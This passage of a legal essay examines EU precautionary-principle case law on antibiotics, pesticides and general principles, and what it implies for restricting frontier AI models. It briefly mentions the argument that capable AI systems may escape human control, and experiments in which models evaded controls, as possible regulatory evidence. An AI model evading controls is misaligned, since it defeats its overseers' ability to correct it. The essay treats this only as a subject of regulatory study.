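The last condition matters for products that companies can sell without approval. Under the Communication, a particular precautionary measure may place the burden of proof on the producer, but the Commission rejected this as a general rule. A regulator could therefore require a particular AI developer to produce safety evidence if it had the power to do so and could justify the requirement in that case. The precautionary principle alone would not allow it to treat every model that has not been proven safe as dangerous.

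The Commission also asked decision-makers to take account of minority scientific views held by credible scientists. This would help a regulator when AI researchers seriously disagree, although taking account of a view does not mean adopting it.

Under the Communication, decision-makers who face an unacceptable risk, scientific uncertainty and public concern "have a duty to find answers", but the answer may be a research project, a recommendation, a public warning or a decision to do nothing. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

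### How the court reviewed proportionality

The court treated the comparison of costs and benefits as part of proportionality. Because agricultural policy involves political choices, the court would annul the ban only if it was manifestly inappropriate or the Council had made a manifest error in weighing the options.

Alpharma argued that the ban could itself harm people. Bacitracin zinc helped prevent an intestinal disease in poultry. Without it, farmers would treat sick birds with stronger antibiotics that were also more important in human medicine, so resistance to those drugs could increase.

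The court looked at Sweden's 1986 ban on antibiotic growth promoters. Animal health suffered significantly for three years, but farmers then overcame the problems through better hygiene, and total antibiotic use on farms fell. The court acknowledged that Sweden was a favourable example, since its farms were less intensive and it accounted for no more than 1.5% of Community production. It still held that the possible side effects of the Community ban did not make it manifestly inappropriate.

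Alpharma also proposed less restrictive measures, including a ban on pharmacies selling antibiotics without a prescription and a gradual phase-out of the additive. The court considered that the ban would address a separate source of resistance. As for the phase-out, experts regarded resistance as virtually irreversible, so the harm might continue for many years after the drug was no longer used.

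Alpharma more modestly asked for another 6 to 12 months of research. Bacitracin zinc had been in animal feed for 40 years, and a British advisory committee had found in 1999 that there was too little information to justify an immediate ban. The court replied that farmers did not need growth promoters to produce meat and could still use four others. The ban was provisional and allowed six months to use up stocks. Public health took precedence over economic considerations, even if some traders suffered substantial losses.

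Alpharma argued that nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis. The Council accepted that it had to do one, and the court found enough analysis in the national and international reports officials had examined. The Council did not have to produce its own figure for the net benefit.

The EU later banned all antibiotics as growth promoters from 2006, under Regulation 1831/2003. A company facing a provisional restriction on an AI model might fairly point out that the restrictions in Pfizer and Alpharma never ended, though scientific review may widen a restriction as well as narrow it.

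### Arbitrary choices and neglected costs

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, in *What Price Safety?* (2002), accepts precaution in limited cases, such as when irreversible damage is imminent, but considers it a poor general basis for regulating risk. He argues that there are more potential risks than any government can control, and that a regulator that acts before anyone can estimate their size has no consistent way to choose between them. The choice may then depend on public alarm, or on an industry's wish to keep out foreign competitors.

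Majone also argues that precaution directs attention to the worst case instead of the expected loss, which weighs each possible loss by its probability. Money and expertise a regulator spends on a small, poorly understood risk cannot go to a large, familiar one. People may die because of this opportunity cost without anyone connecting their deaths to the decision.

One of his examples is the EU's strict limits on aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces on nuts and cereals. World Bank economists had estimated that, compared with international standards, the limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year and cut African exports of the affected foods to Europe by 64%.

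The antibiotics judgments are open to this criticism because the authority sets its own level of acceptable risk and the court then reviews the result leniently. Paskalev (2012) argues that uncertainty in regulating new technologies gives wide discretion to regulators, who are usually unelected, and that when they try to justify their decisions by science, they end up deferring to scientific bodies with even less legitimacy.

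Segnana defends the court, arguing that independent advice, a careful examination and published reasons give judges something to check, while the decision about acceptable risk stays with people who have political responsibility. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well in a single case. It does not address opportunity costs, because a court reviewing one ban does not ask whether the same resources would have saved more lives elsewhere.

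The priority of health over economic considerations does not help either, since a health measure may worsen someone else's health. The Commission's requirement to compare the overall consequences of action and inaction is more useful, but it works only if authorities apply it seriously and courts are willing to check that they have.

### Risks on both sides and the innovation principle

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong form of precaution gives no guidance because every option carries some risk. A rule against uncertain risks would prohibit both supplying a new medicine that might have side effects and withholding it from patients who might die without it. In his view, the rule appears to favour one side only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They tend to fear losses more than they value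 gains they never receive, and they remember vivid events more easily.

Alpharma made this kind of argument about stronger antibiotics, and similar arguments apply to frontier AI. Delaying a model might postpone medical research or leave in place software flaws that the model would have helped repair.

Supporters of an innovation principle want the law to correct this imbalance. The European Risk Forum, an industry-backed think tank, promoted the idea from 2013. The principle would also require legislators considering a precautionary measure to take full account of its effect on innovation. The best argument for it is that people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market rarely know it, so they do not complain to a regulator or bring a case.

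Sunstein's objection is much less effective against weaker forms of precaution, as he accepts. The Commission's conditions require an authority to examine the risks of both acting and not acting. Lost innovation also already counts as a disadvantage of the measure in the proportionality assessment. A separate innovation principle may therefore add little, unless it is meant to give innovation more weight than it has now.

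Supporters of an innovation principle could try to derive it as the court derived precaution in *Artegodan*. Article 173 TFEU encourages innovation in industry and directs the EU to pursue that aim through its other policies too. But the Treaty requires a high level of health protection and does not require a similar level of support for innovation. The comparison mainly shows how easily a lawyer can build competing principles from scattered treaty articles.

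### Catastrophic risks with unknown probabilities

Sunstein makes an exception, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate. In such cases regulators may sensibly use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should still consider costs and check that the precaution does not create a catastrophic risk of its own.

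**Example – a delay when the probability is unknown**

In a hypothetical case, delaying an AI model for six months would cost society €1 billion and prevent any chance of a disaster costing €1 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if releasing the model now carries more than a 0.1% chance of the disaster, because the expected loss would then be more than €1 billion (0.1% of €1 trillion).

If the evidence supports a probability of 0.001%, the expected loss is €10 million and the regulator should allow the release. At 5%, the expected loss is €50 billion and the regulator should delay the release.

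If experts find both figures credible and have no good way to choose between them, the calculation no longer gives an answer. Under maximin, the regulator would delay the release, since losing €1 billion is far better than losing €1 trillion. It would have to reconsider if the delay could also lead to a disaster, for example because hospitals needed the model to repair their systems before an attack.

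This exception still requires evidence. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and a regulator that applied maximin to every imagined one would again face the problem Majone describes. The court's test excludes such cases by requiring scientific support for the risk. Once that support exists, the authority may act on a lower probability if the harm would be severe or irreversible, which brings the law fairly close to Sunstein's position. The main difference is that Sunstein is advising regulators on how to decide, while the court was ruling on what the law lets them do.

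### Applying the test to a technology with no long record of harm

To meet the test in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, a regulator needs to identify a particular harm, explain how the product could cause it and support that explanation with current science. It does not need a record of injuries. For a new AI model, the evidence might include controlled tests of the model, studies of earlier models with similar abilities and the opinions of independent experts.

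A general argument that very capable systems may one day escape human control would probably not justify restricting a particular model. The argument may be right, but a court could regard it as conjecture without research connecting it to that model or similar ones. Experiments in which similar models evaded controls would considerably strengthen the case for a restriction, even if experts disagreed about what would happen outside the laboratory.

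Reasoning from similar products is also less reliable for AI than for antibiotics. Scientists had studied the spread of resistance for decades and could describe the biological mechanism. Two AI models with similar designs may behave differently because their developers used different training or safeguards. A regulator would have to explain which features the models share and why those features produce the risk.

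Proportionality would be a greater obstacle for an AI regulator than it was for the Council. Farmers could produce meat without growth promoters, whereas a frontier model may have many valuable uses and no close substitute. A developer can also limit access or tighten safeguards, so a court might expect the regulator to explain why those steps were not enough. This would be easier to explain for downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

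A short delay for specific tests would be easier to defend than an indefinite one. The regulator should say what it needs to find out, who must produce the evidence and when it will review the decision. It should act promptly on the results, since a finding about one model may be of little use in assessing the next.

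## Paraquat and Blaise: when precaution obliges an authority to act

Companies brought *Artegodan*, *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* because they thought the authorities had gone too far. Most EU court cases on precaution are of this kind. In *UPL Europe Ltd and Indofil Industries (Netherlands) BV v European Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2025), for example, two companies challenged the Commission's refusal to renew its approval of the fungicide mancozeb.

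When a court upholds a ban in such a case, it confirms that the authority could lawfully act, but it does not have to decide whether the authority could lawfully have done nothing. Courts address whether there was a duty to act only when someone challenges a measure as too weak.

The EU courts have rarely examined whether a Commission measure was too weak to comply with the precautionary principle. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2021) found only two such cases, both brought by member states. Environmental groups could seldom challenge these measures directly because of strict rules on standing (the right to bring a case).

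Evidence against an approval is also harder to assemble than evidence against a restriction. A company challenging a restriction can cite studies that found no harm, while someone challenging an approval usually has to rely on missing data, conflicting results and questions nobody has investigated.

### The paraquat approval

Paraquat is the active substance in one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. Manufacturers had sold it for about 60 years, but 13 countries, including Sweden, had banned it.

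EU law already required prior authorisation. Under Directive 91/414, pesticides could contain only active substances on an approved list, with some transitional exceptions. Several producers applied in 1993 to have paraquat added, and the Commission agreed in December 2003, subject to conditions meant to reduce the risks. *Court of First Instance Quashes Commission Directive on Paraquat* (2007), a briefing from the environmental policy institute IEEP, reports that Sweden, Denmark, Austria and Finland had voted against the proposal. Sweden, supported by the other three, then asked the court to annul the approval.

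In *Sweden v Commission*, the Court of First Instance (2007) found serious gaps in the Commission's evidence.

- **Parkinson's disease.** Researchers had studied a possible link with paraquat. The applicant never mentioned the issue and the Commission did not assess the literature, but its report still said there were no signs that paraquat harmed the nervous system.
- **Knapsack spraying.** A French study of workers' exposure advised against using paraquat with a knapsack sprayer. The study had played an important part in the Commission's decision, yet nobody had put it through the required assessment procedure.
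- **Exposure above the limit.** In a Guatemalan study, one worker's exposure reached 118% of the acceptable level, although the worker had used paraquat under the proposed conditions.
- **Hares and birds.** The Commission said it had based its assessment on 14 uses of paraquat. It had examined the effects on hares in only one of them and on birds in only one other, and gave no reason for leaving out the remaining 12. It also had too little evidence that its measures to protect hares would work.

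The court annulled the approval.

### What the court required of the Commission

The court read Article 5 of the directive, which set the conditions for approval, together with the precautionary principle. It held that solid evidence that "may reasonably raise doubts as to the safety of a substance" justified, in principle, refusing approval, even if the science remained unsettled. The Commission could rely on restrictions to make a substance safe enough only if the evidence established beyond reasonable doubt that they would do so.

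*Artegodan* contains a similar test, but there the authority had to produce the evidence of doubt because the drugs were already authorised. Paraquat's producers were asking for approval, so unresolved doubts counted against them.

The Commission had to refuse approval, although the word "justifies" might suggest that it had a choice. The court held that the Commission had acted unlawfully by approving paraquat despite the doubts. IEEP likewise understood the judgment to mean that a substance should not, in principle, be approved in these circumstances.

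It is less clear how much of this came from precaution. The directive prohibited any exposure above the acceptable level, and 118% is above it however the principle is read. Leonelli accepts that the Commission may simply have made a manifest error, but infers that the court would have annulled the approval even if workers' exposure had stayed within the limit, because the other risks were so serious. This is possible, but the court did not have to decide it.

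Precaution probably mattered more where the directive gave no figure. It helped the court treat the French study's advice as a reason for doubt and insist on evidence that the safeguards worked.

### France v Commission: the challenge that failed

In *France v Commission* (2011), the General Court rejected a challenge to a weaker rule on transmissible spongiform encephalopathies (TSEs), a group of brain diseases that includes BSE and also affects sheep and goats.

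EU law had required farmers to cull a whole flock after a TSE outbreak. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 September 2009* (2009), a 2007 regulation ended this obligation where tests had excluded BSE, and allowed alternatives. France argued that other TSEs might also infect people and that the tests used to tell the diseases apart might be unreliable.

In September 2007 a judge suspended the relaxed rules until the final judgment. According to the legal database Lexploria's summary of the order, France's claim needed in-depth examination because genuine scientific uncertainties appeared to remain. The Commission obtained further scientific advice and in June 2008 adopted a revised regulation that still relaxed the original restrictions.

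The General Court upheld that regulation, as Agence Europe's *Commission regulation on combating TSE is valid* (2011) reported. France appealed and lost again two years later, according to Agence Europe's *Encephalopathy decision goes against France* (2013).

France's only legal argument was that the Commission had infringed the precautionary principle. To succeed, France needed evidence strong enough to make the Commission's factual assessments implausible. Leonelli notes that the court repeatedly described the risks as "low", "very low" or "extremely low". As in *Pfizer*, the court left the authority to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

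France did obtain a delay through interim measures. In *Pfizer* the president of the court had refused to suspend the antibiotics ban, so in both cases the stricter rule applied while the judges examined the science. Someone seeking to delay a product may therefore get further with an application for interim measures than with the main claim. This worked for France because suspending the new regulation left an older, stricter rule in force. If the law had never restricted the practice, the suspension would not have delayed it.

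### Leonelli's explanation

Leonelli concludes that the EU courts apply a "quantitative threshold". They find a breach when both the risk and the scientific uncertainty are very high, because the authority can then hardly have been aiming for a high level of protection. They do not decide whether a smaller uncertain risk is worth running. Leonelli regards that question as central to precaution but thinks judges are right to leave it to politicians. In challenges to legislation rather than Commission measures, she expects the courts to find a breach only if "robust legal elements" support it.

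A narrower version of this thesis is that courts enforce precaution against weak measures only where legislation sets a firm threshold. The first two cases cannot show which version is right, because paraquat posed serious risks and also exceeded a legal limit, while the risks in *France v Commission* were low and France could not point to a similar limit. Later cases better separate the seriousness of the risk from the existence of a legal limit.

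### Blaise: how a criminal trial reached the Court of Justice

*Blaise*, a 2019 Grand Chamber judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the EU's pesticide regulation, arose from a criminal case in the French department of Ariège. On 27 September 2016, Mathieu Blaise and 20 other people entered shops and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate and glass display cases. In their defence, they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle, saying they had wanted to warn the shops and their customers, prevent sales without sufficient warnings, and protect public health and their own.

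The criminal court in Foix doubted whether EU legislation protected people fully. It asked the Court of Justice whether Regulation 1107/2009 was valid, using Article 267 TFEU, which lets national courts refer questions about the meaning or validity of EU law. Under the regulation, which replaced Directive 91/414, the EU approves active substances and the member states authorise the finished products.

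The European Parliament and the Commission argued that the Court of Justice should not answer the Foix court's questions, because the validity of the regulation could not affect the prosecutions. The Court of Justice disagreed. It presumes that a national court's questions are relevant and refuses to answer only in limited situations, such as when the problem is hypothetical or the question obviously has nothing to do with the case. The Foix court had explained that, under French criminal law, finding the regulation invalid might remove the legal element of the offence.

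People who cannot bring a direct action can therefore still obtain a ruling from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. They need a genuine national case and a judge willing to refer it, and the judge chooses the questions. The Foix court asked about the general regulation, not the approval of glyphosate, so the Court of Justice did not review that approval.

### The legislature's obligation

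The Court of Justice applied precaution outside environmental policy, mentioning public health policy and health measures adopted under agricultural or internal market policy. It relied on its own earlier judgments and did not cite *Artegodan*.

It then held that the EU legislature has "an obligation" to comply with the precautionary principle when it adopts rules on placing pesticides on the market. The legislature could not meet this obligation merely by stating in the regulation that its provisions were based on precaution.

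This duty concerns how to legislate. The Court of Justice did not say that the legislature must regulate every product that might be dangerous, so someone complaining that no rules exist can make little use of the passage.

The duty also concerns information more than prohibition. The Court of Justice kept to its usual wording that authorities "may" take protective measures when a risk is uncertain. But it required the legislature to provide a framework that gave authorities enough information to assess health risks properly. That assessment had to identify the possible harm and use the most reliable scientific data and the latest international research.

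The Court of Justice reviewed the regulation only for a manifest error of assessment, because the legislature had to balance several objectives and apply complex criteria. It rejected all four of the Foix court's challenges.

| Challenge to the regulation | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| It does not define "active substance" precisely, so applicants can choose which ingredient the authorities examine | Applicants must identify every ingredient that meets the regulation's criteria, and may lose their authorisation if they omit one |
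| Applicants supply the safety tests themselves, without an independent counter-analysis, and can keep the results confidential | Applicants have to prove their case, authorities must assess it independently, and the public can see much of the file |
| It ignores the combined effects of several substances | Authorities must consider known cumulative and synergistic effects, both for the active substance and for the finished product |
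| It exempts finished products from tests for cancer and long-term toxicity | Authorities must refuse a product with such effects, so they need enough evidence to exclude the risk |

The Court of Justice answered most of these points by reading the regulation strictly. For example, the regulation does not list the toxicity tests that a finished product must undergo, but it allows authorisation only if the product has no immediate or delayed harmful effect on human health. The Court reasoned that cursory tests could not establish this.

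It took a similar approach to studies supplied by applicants. Authorities must consider relevant evidence that might contradict those studies, and may not give the applicant's work "preponderant weight" in every case. If the evidence is insufficient, they must ask for more. If the applicant still does not prove that the product meets the conditions, they are "bound" to reject the application.

The activists' challenge to the regulation therefore failed, but the judgment gave later claimants specific duties to rely on when contesting decisions made under it. *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the case, criticises the Court of Justice for testing only whether the regulation was adequate in general and ignoring problems in how it was applied. The criticism is fair in practice, since a good rule does little to control pesticides if authorities do not follow it. But the Court's distinction is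 legally defensible, because applying a regulation badly does not make it invalid.

*Blaise* also fits Leonelli's explanation. Sweden could compare the paraquat approval with the conditions in a directive. The Foix court was questioning the legislation that set such conditions, so it could compare that legislation only with broad principles in the Treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Confédération paysanne: a duty without a numerical limit

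A year before *Blaise*, the Court of Justice enforced precaution in *Confédération paysanne* (2018), a case with no numerical limit. The case also came from a French court and concerned mutagenesis, a group of techniques for altering an organism's genes.

A 2001 directive requires a risk assessment before anyone releases genetically modified organisms into the environment, but it exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis. Scientists had since developed new mutagenesis techniques, and the French court asked whether the exemption covered those too and, if so, whether it was compatible with the precautionary principle.

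Advocate General Bobek thought the exemption covered the new techniques. He argued that precaution could not justify rewriting the directive, and that it did not apply to risks nobody had scientifically identified.

Leonelli considers the second argument circular. The claimants wanted assessments because nobody knew what the risks were, so the lack of known risks was hardly a reason to refuse the assessments. For the same reason, the rule in *Pfizer* that precaution cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk makes sense for bans, but may be too strict for a requirement to investigate.

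The Court of Justice did not follow Bobek and held that the new techniques were not exempt from the directive. According to its preamble, the directive should not apply to techniques with a long record of safe use, and the new techniques had no such record. The court also considered their risks comparable to those of older forms of genetic modification that the directive covered. A broad exemption would have undermined the directive's aim and failed to respect the precautionary principle.

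The case contradicts the idea that courts need a firm numerical threshold. It fits Leonelli's broader view better, because the preamble gave the judges a solid legal reason for their interpretation. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), by contrast, the Court of Justice upheld a simplified approval procedure for some genetically modified foods, although the national court had doubted whether the procedure produced enough information. Leonelli found the Court's review highly deferential.

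The remedy in *Confédération paysanne* was also modest. Developers of the new organisms had to go through a risk assessment, and authorities could still approve the organisms.

### The pesticide judgments of 2024 to 2026

A 2021 change to the EU's Aarhus Regulation lets environmental groups ask the Commission to review its pesticide approvals, and sue if it refuses. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe used this procedure to challenge the approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide.

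According to the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had identified high risks to aquatic life, to honeybees, and to other insects and similar animals outside the treated fields. The Commission still renewed the approval until January 2029, relying on measures to reduce the risks.

PAN Europe argued, among other things, that this infringed the precautionary principle, as Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) notes. It initially lost in February 2024, as EU Law Live's *General Court upholds approval renewal of cypermethrin despite identified risks* reports.

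The Court of Justice reversed the decision in December 2025. According to PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), the General Court had failed to check whether the measures to protect insects were realistic. One measure assumed that farmers could reduce spray drift by 99%, according to the group's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*. Applying *Blaise*, the Court of Justice also held that the Commission had to show, rather than presume, that the long-term toxicity of a representative product had been assessed.

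PAN Europe won the case and naturally emphasises what helps its campaign, but its account suggests that Leonelli's quantitative threshold is now too narrow. EFSA had described several risks as high, but the Commission lost because it could not show that the approval met the regulation's conditions. The judges needed neither a numerical limit nor their own estimate of how dangerous cypermethrin was.

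In November 2025 the General Court also scrutinised the Commission's repeated extensions of the approvals of boscalid, dimoxystrobin and glyphosate, each of which had been extended at least four times. The Commission may temporarily extend an approval if the renewal procedure is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control. *Plant protection products* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that such extensions may not be automatic or systematic, and that the Commission must check whether the applicant contributed to the delay.

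The claimant in the glyphosate case also alleged a breach of the precautionary principle, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025). But the court's press release attributes the result to the conditions for extending an approval. Where legislation sets a specific condition, a claimant may not need the precautionary principle to win.

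A successful challenge does not immediately remove a product from the market. In these cases the courts annulled the Commission's refusals to review its approvals and left the Commission to reconsider them. The glyphosate claimant sued again in September 2026. Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026) accuses the Commission of refusing to implement the judgment. A separate challenge to glyphosate's 2023 ten-year renewal was still undecided at the end of October, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

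### What made the duty enforceable

The successful pesticide challenges depended on prior authorisation. Because nobody may market a pesticide without approval, an authority has to make a decision that someone can challenge. If a court annuls the approval, as it did with paraquat, the legal basis for selling the product disappears. Developers of frontier AI can generally release a model without prior approval, so there may be no decision to annul.

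The courts also had a statutory safety standard, so they did not have to decide for themselves how much risk from weedkiller was acceptable. The legislation required an absence of harmful effects on health or set a maximum exposure. A general instruction to take account of safety would have given them much less guidance.

The third element was a dossier that judges could check. The rules specified what evidence an applicant had to provide and who had to assess it. The court could therefore see, without settling any scientific dispute, that nobody had reviewed the research on Parkinson's disease and that the Commission had skipped most of the proposed uses.

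Outsiders need access to the file to find such gaps. Under the pesticide regulation, EFSA publishes a summary of each applicant's dossier, but campaigners have had to fight for other documents. In March 2026 the General Court held that the Commission should have given ClientEarth documents on pesticide approvals (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026, *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*).

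**Example – the same gap in two legal systems**

A developer has tested whether an AI model gives dangerous help in chemistry but hasn't run a similar test for biology. The regulator knows this and takes no action against the model.

In the first country, a developer needs approval before release, and the law requires evidence that the model does not substantially help people make weapons of either kind. The regulator has approved the model. A campaign group with the right to sue could point to the missing biology tests, and a court could annul the approval without deciding how dangerous the model is. The developer would then have to withhold the model until the regulator approved it again.

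In the second country, developers may release models freely and the regulator has the power to restrict them. The group would first have to show that a court could review the regulator's inaction. If it succeeded, the court would probably tell the regulator to consider the evidence properly. The model would remain available in the meantime, unless the court ordered otherwise.

The legislature can also weaken the rules that made the pesticide cases possible. In September 2026 the member states backed a bill that would extend approval periods and allow more exceptions, according to PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026), which opposes it. Maurin's *EU-Pläne zu Pestizidzulassung* (2026) reported in November that the Commission wants to approve most active substances without a time limit. If approvals no longer expired, claimants would have fewer renewals and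 extensions to challenge. They could still argue that the new law infringes the precautionary principle, but under *Blaise* they would have to show that the legislature had made a manifest error.

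## Audiolux: why the Court sometimes refuses to infer a general principle

The pesticide claimants could rely on legislation that already set conditions for approval. If no legislation restricts the release of a frontier model, someone who wants to stop the release has to ask a court to infer the rule itself. The Court of Justice refused a request of this kind in *Audiolux* (2009), a dispute between shareholders in a broadcasting group, although it had found a general principle against age discrimination in *Mangold* (2005).

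### How the EU courts find general principles

The treaties have never given much guidance on where general principles come from. According to Tridimas, in *The general principles of EU law and the Europeanisation of national laws*, the original treaty expressly mentioned them only in its rule on the Community's liability for damage. The EU courts have since drawn on three main sources.

- **National traditions.** The Court of Justice looks for values that the member states' constitutions share. It does not require all of them to agree, but the idea needs fairly wide acceptance. In *D and Sweden v Council* (2001) it declined to treat a same-sex partnership under national law as a marriage, and hinted that it might have gone further with more support in national laws.
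- **International instruments.** The main example is the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 6(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the fundamental rights in the Convention are general principles of EU law.
- **The scheme of the treaties.** The Court infers some principles from the system and purpose of the treaties as a whole. It established in this way that EU law takes priority over conflicting national law.

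*Artegodan* used the last method, combining several treaty articles without examining whether national constitutions recognised precaution.

Tridimas suggests that a general principle must have a minimum content that a court can enforce without legislation, apply across the legal system, and be important enough to have constitutional status. He would reserve the term for principles that limit public power and protect individuals, such as proportionality. Precaution fits this description poorly because it usually gives authorities a reason to restrict what people do.

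### The dispute over RTL Group

*Arrêt « Audiolux »* (Corbisier, 2010) reports that in early 2001 the German company Bertelsmann owned 37% of RTL Group, the Belgian company Groupe Bruxelles Lambert (GBL) owned 30% and the British company Pearson Television owned 22%. Audiolux was among the small shareholders who held the other 11%.

GBL then exchanged its RTL shares for a 25.1% stake in Bertelsmann. This gave Bertelsmann 67% of RTL, enough under Luxembourg law to change RTL's articles of association.

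Audiolux and other minority shareholders argued that Bertelsmann had paid GBL a premium for control and that they should have shared in it. They asked the Luxembourg courts to cancel the deal or compensate them, for example by making the buyer exchange their shares at the same rate or pay €270 each.

No Luxembourg legislation at the time covered the sale of a controlling stake, so the shareholders argued that EU law contained a general principle of equal treatment of shareholders. They relied on several specific EU measures, including the mandatory bid rule (Mucciarelli 2010, *Equal treatment of shareholders and European Union law*). That rule, in a 2004 directive on takeovers, requires anyone who gains control of a listed company to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. It did not apply to Audiolux's case because the directive was adopted three years after the sale.

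The shareholders lost twice in Luxembourg before the country's Court of Cassation referred the question to the Court of Justice.

### Why the Court refused

The Court of Justice held that EU law contained no such principle. It first objected that each provision covered a well-defined situation. The takeover directive, for example, applied only to listed companies. The provisions lacked the "general, comprehensive character" of general principles, and the existence of several was not enough to establish one.

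The Court also reasoned that accepting the claim would mean deciding whether minority shareholders needed special protection when control changed hands. That would require weighing their interests against those of the dominant shareholder and considering the effects on takeovers in general. Legal certainty also required a specific rule, so that the people affected could know their obligations and plan accordingly.

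The Court considered these choices for the legislature to make. General principles have constitutional rank, but the rule Audiolux wanted was so detailed that it needed legislation.

The shareholders could not avoid this problem by relying on the ordinary principle of equal treatment, even though it is a general principle. The Court held that equal treatment could not by itself create a particular obligation for the dominant shareholder or determine when it would arise (Lourenço 2018, *Direitos e princípios na Carta e princípios gerais de Direito da União*). The same reasoning could apply to AI. A claimant might persuade a court that precaution is a general principle and still fail to establish a specific duty to withhold models.

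Advocate General Trstenjak had advised the Court to reject the claim. She pointed out that national takeover rules had differed widely before the directive. Recognising the principle would also, in effect, have applied the directive to past transactions, which the legislature clearly had not intended.

Corbisier approves of the Court's caution because large sums were at stake and the proposed principle was vague. She notes that the Court did not decide whether a company must treat its own shareholders equally. Mazur likewise argues in *Equal Treatment of Shareholders Following the Audiolux Case* that the judgment did not end the debate over whether equal treatment is a general principle of company law.

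### Mangold: a general principle against age discrimination

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 22 November 2005* (2005), usually known as *Mangold*, answered questions from a labour court in Munich. Werner Mangold, aged 56, had signed a fixed-term contract to work for a lawyer. German law normally required employers to justify a fixed term, but exempted contracts with workers aged 52 or over.

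The exception was meant to help older unemployed people find work. The Court accepted that aim but held that the law went further than necessary. According to Agence Europe's *German law authorising conclusion of fixed-term contracts for all over 52*, the Court was concerned that a large group of workers could miss out on stable employment for much of their careers purely because of their age.

An EU directive of 2000 prohibited age discrimination at work, but Germany still had time to implement it. Directives also cannot impose obligations on private employers by themselves. The Court avoided both obstacles by holding that the prohibition was a general principle that came from international instruments and the constitutional traditions common to the member states, and that the directive only provided a framework for applying it. National courts therefore had to disregard the German exception.

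*Kücükdeveci Mangold Revisited* (De Mol, 2010) records criticism of the *Mangold* judgment from several advocates general and from member states. Roman Herzog, a former president of Germany, and Lüder Gerken also criticised it in an article called "Stop the European Court of Justice".

The critics had a good case. Few national constitutions expressly prohibited age discrimination at the time, so the evidence of a common tradition was weak. The Court also gave effect to the directive's main prohibition before the member states' deadline for implementing it had passed. Even Tridimas, who thinks the Court was right to distinguish constitutional principles from detailed rules, says the relationship between the principle and the directive rests on "shaky grounds".

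The best defence is that the EU legislature had already decided to prohibit age discrimination at work and had set out the details in the directive, so the Court did not have to design a policy. Once the German courts disregarded the exception, the ordinary rule applied and employers had to justify fixed terms for workers of any age. In *Audiolux* there was no such rule to fall back on, so the Court would have had to write one.

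The Court confirmed the principle in *Kücükdeveci* (2010), when it could also cite the prohibition of age discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Lourenço doubts that the cases are consistent. If needing legislation to make it work renders a principle unsuitable, that should also have counted against the principle in *Mangold*, since the Court relied on the directive to apply it. *Sturgeon* creates a similar difficulty, because the Court extended compensation to delayed air passengers only a month after *Audiolux*. *Audiolux* is therefore a strong argument against detailed judge-made rules, but it does not guarantee that the Court will refuse to make one.

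### A test drawn from the three cases

No EU court has set out a single test for recognising a general principle. The answers to four questions explain most of the difference between *Artegodan*, *Mangold* and *Audiolux*.

| Question | *Artegodan* | *Mangold* | *Audiolux* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source in the treaties or only in legislation? | In the treaties | In national constitutional traditions and international instruments | Only in legislation and non-binding texts |
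| Does it recur across policies? | Precaution appears once, but a high level of protection recurs | Equal treatment applies throughout EU law | The provisions concern companies and financial markets |
| Is its content definite enough to apply? | Partly, because authorities must respond to specific potential risks but usually choose how | Yes, with help from the directive | No, because the Court would have had to supply the conditions |
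| Does it leave the legislature's choices intact? | Yes, if authorities use only the powers they already have | Mostly at EU level, but it overrode a German law and an EU deadline | No |

*Mangold* shows that a principle need not be based on a treaty article, provided it has some source above ordinary legislation. It also shows that the Court will sometimes tolerate interference with legislative choices when a fundamental value is at stake.

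It is difficult for a claimant to answer the questions about content and legislative choice convincingly at the same time. A very general principle gives a court little to apply, but adding the missing details makes it look more like legislation. A claimant can reduce this difficulty by finding existing legislation that supplies the details, as the directive did in *Mangold*.

### "Authorities must take precautions against serious AI risks"

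Under the reasoning in *Artegodan*, the precautionary principle has a source in the treaties and applies across EU policies, so it is not new.

The precautionary principle is vague, since it does not say which risks are serious or which precautions are enough. But a court could enforce its core, the authority's duty to examine the evidence and give reasons.

The candidate principle leaves the legislature's choices intact only if it concerns how authorities use existing powers. A claimant who invoked it to force the EU to create new powers would face another obstacle, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights distinguishes "rights" from "principles". Under the Charter's official explanations, principles take effect through legislation or executive action, and courts use them only to interpret those measures and review their legality.

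Lourenço notes that the explanations treat precaution as one of these weaker principles, although many writers consider it a full general principle. Writing before *Blaise*, she found the Court of Justice reluctant to adopt *Artegodan*'s classification.

In *Glatzel* (2014) the Court held that the Charter's principle on the integration of people with disabilities did not require the legislature "to adopt any specific measure". If precaution works the same way, a court could use it to annul a careless decision about an AI model but could not order the legislature to set up a licensing system.

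### "Frontier models must not be released until shown safe"

The obligation to prove safety before sale looks like a more precise candidate for a general principle, but it has no comparable source in the treaties. As the cases on medicines and pesticides showed, it comes from legislation on particular products.

The EU requires prior authorisation in several unrelated fields, so this pattern is much broader than the company-law provisions in *Audiolux*. But each system has its own criteria, and companies can sell many other products without approval. This suggests that the EU decides case by case which products need prior authorisation.

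The wording also leaves a court much to decide. Even a fairly simple obligation needs a lot of detail, as you can see in Luxembourg's law implementing the takeover directive, which Corbisier describes.

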